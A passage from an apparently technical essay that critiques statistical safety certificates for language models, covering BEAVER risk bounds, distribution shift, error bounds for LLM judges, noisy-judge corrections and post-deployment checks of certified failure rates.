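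On the privacy task, BEAVER certified between 145 and 162 of the 300 prompts as risky, depending on the model. The lowest count gives an interval from 42.6% to 54.1%, which is the basis for the claim that at least 42% of contexts are risky for each of the five models. The paper's introduction extends this claim to all three tasks, but the results support only 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxicity. Each interval has a separate 5% chance of error. The 99% intervals are therefore a better basis for a claim about all five models together, and they support a figure of 40% on privacy.

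The 42% is a share of prompts, not of answers. A prompt counts as risky if it leaks more than 10% of the time, so this figure alone implies only that at least about 4% of answers leak. The average bounds are more informative here, putting the leak probability at 46% to 53% across the five models.

The upper end of each interval is not a valid upper limit on the true share of risky prompts, because prompts that BEAVER leaves undecided count as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the interval is 14% to 23%, but 104 of the 300 prompts were undecided. Counting only the 142 prompts that BEAVER certified as safe gives a valid upper limit, which is about 58% of the distribution.

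The privacy distribution is also narrow, since its 10,000 prompts all come from one persona and 50 requests. If a leak depends mainly on whose address the prompt asks for, the results tell us only as much about other people as 50 draws would, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way instead of 6. A leak also doesn't always show that the model memorised the address. Each request lists five other addresses from the same email domain, and if they follow a pattern such as first.last@company.com, the model can guess the requested address.

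Sampling is unnecessary for distributions this small. Privacy prompts took 0.4 seconds each when many ran in parallel, so BEAVER could check all 10,000 in a little over an hour. The other two distributions would take less than six hours each. This would give an exact count of the prompts that BEAVER certifies as risky.

For large distributions, exact bounds on each prompt do not reduce the number of prompts needed to confirm a very low failure rate. Suppose BEAVER proved that none of the sampled prompts could produce a forbidden answer. One prompt in a million might still produce one every time, and ruling that out would take the same three million prompts. At 4.7 seconds per prompt, the speed of the secure-code tests, checking them would take more than five months of computing.

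### When the deployed prompts are different

The most obvious objection to these certificates is that people may use the model in ways the distribution does not cover. In the driving tests, for example, the certified share of correct answers for the same model and the same question about a right turn was 78% to 88% in clear weather but only 3% to 10% in rain.

Even a small difference between the certificate's distribution of prompts and the deployed one matters when the certified failure rate is low. Suppose a certificate shows a failure rate of at most 0.001, but 1% of deployed prompts are of a kind that the certificate's distribution never produces. If the model fails on all of these, its failure rate can reach about 0.011, eleven times the certified limit. In general, the failure rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0.01 here.

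*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies the error rate of a judge, a language model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe. It does not certify the failure rate of the model being monitored. A PAC-Bayes bound starts from the judge's error rate on its own training examples and adds a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what the judge learned. For example, if 80 bits are enough and the judge mislabels 10% of 792 examples, the bound certifies that its true error rate, on new examples from the same distribution, is at most about 27%. With 300,000 examples, the limit would be about 11%.

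This certificate assumes that four things stay fixed after certification: the monitored model's weights, its decoding procedure, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the distribution of users' prompts. If a change to any of them alters the distribution of prompts and answers, the certificate has to be recomputed. Lamb and colleagues consider guarantees that hold under such changes to be beyond the scope of their work. A Clopper-Pearson certificate for the model itself depends on the same four conditions, so a developer who edits the system prompt every month would need a new one every month.

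Chaudhary and colleagues reply that Lumos programs are easy to change, so certification can keep up with new threats. Switching a driving test from rain to clear weather requires only a small edit to the scene. Such edits help only after someone notices that the prompts have changed.

Testers can also allow for some change by covering a set of distributions, as Wang and colleagues do for image classifiers in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*. But if the set only limits the factor by which each prompt's probability can grow, it excludes newly invented attacks that previously had zero probability. Drawing test prompts from real traffic makes the distribution more realistic, but that distribution still describes only past use.

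### When the judge makes mistakes

The other main objection is that the interval measures how often the judge reports a failure, which may differ from how often the model fails. Judges can be quite inaccurate. On a dataset of about 300,000 labelled examples, the best certificates that Lamb and colleagues obtained limited the judges' error rates to between 17% and 23%. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the judge's accuracy, but leave improving judges to others.

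Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct the test instead. Suppose the judge flags a share t of true failures and a share f of acceptable answers. If the model's failure rate is R, the judge flags a share f + (t − f)R of all answers. To show that R is below a limit α, the tester can therefore show that the flagged share is below

L = f + (t − f)α.

With t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and α = 0.25, for example, L is 0.3.

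The tester does not know t and f, but can estimate them by having people label a small set of answers that the judge has also seen. The estimates may be wrong, so the corrected test requires the flagged share to be below a stricter threshold:

L − 1.645 √( L(1 − L)/n + α² t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/m₀ ).

The judge alone labels n answers, and the human-labelled set contains m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable answers. The three terms under the root allow for chance errors in the flagged share, in t and in f. With the factor 1.645, a model at the limit has about a 5% chance of being certified.

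This correction makes it harder for good models to pass. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 15% and the tester wants to show that it is below 25%, using 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers. The formulas of Feng and colleagues give the following values for the test's power, or probability of success.

| Method | Probability of certifying the model |
| --- | --- |
| 100 human labels, no judge | 79% |
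| Judge that is right 80% of the time | 42% |
| Judge that is right 90% of the time | 82% |
| Judge that is right 95% of the time | 99% |

With the weakest judge, the tester would do better to ignore the 10,000 verdicts and use the human labels alone. The loss of power comes mostly from uncertainty about the judge's error rates, not from the errors themselves. If the tester knew the rates exactly, they could certify the model almost every time, even with that judge. Feng and colleagues prove that estimating the rates always reduces the test's power, and more human labels make the reduction smaller.

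In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments and on a chatbot's answers, the corrected test kept false certifications near 5%, and it beat human labels alone when the judge was accurate. An existing method, prediction-powered inference, usually had more power than the corrected test. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled set and uses the judge's verdicts to correct for chance differences between that set and the larger one. Feng and colleagues accept the lower power because their test also shows how reliable the judge is.

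The paper describes the 5% limit as guaranteed, but its theorem allows an additional error that shrinks as the number of labels grows. The paper also warns that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, which is where safety certificates matter most. Suppose a judge catches every failure but also flags 0.1% of acceptable answers, and the tester wants to confirm a failure rate below one in a million. Estimating the false-alarm rate precisely enough would take about 2.7 billion human labels.

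People would have much less work if they checked only the answers that the judge flags. If the judge catches at least 90% of failures, 3.3 million answers without a confirmed failure would show that the failure rate is at most one in a million, and people would have to read only about 3,300 of them. But the tester would still need evidence that the judge catches 90% of failures, and rare failures are hard to collect. A judge's error rates can also change with the prompts, so people have to label answers to prompts from the distribution that the certificate describes.

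### Checking certificates after deployment

Comparing certificates with failure rates observed after deployment would settle both objections. Before release, a developer would publish the distribution of prompts, the judge and the certified limit. After release, people would label a random sample of the model's answers to real users. If the certified limit was 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 answers should contain no more than about 100 failures. If the limit still held, the probability of seeing 130 or more would be only about 0.2%.

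If a certificate failed this test, people could relabel the original test answers by hand. Finding many failures that the judge had missed would suggest that its errors were the cause, while finding that its labels were accurate would suggest that the prompts or the model had changed. If the limits held for many models over several months, that would be good evidence that testers can write distributions resembling real use. If the limits failed mainly when new attacks appeared, developers could still rely on certificates for ordinary use, but not for security.
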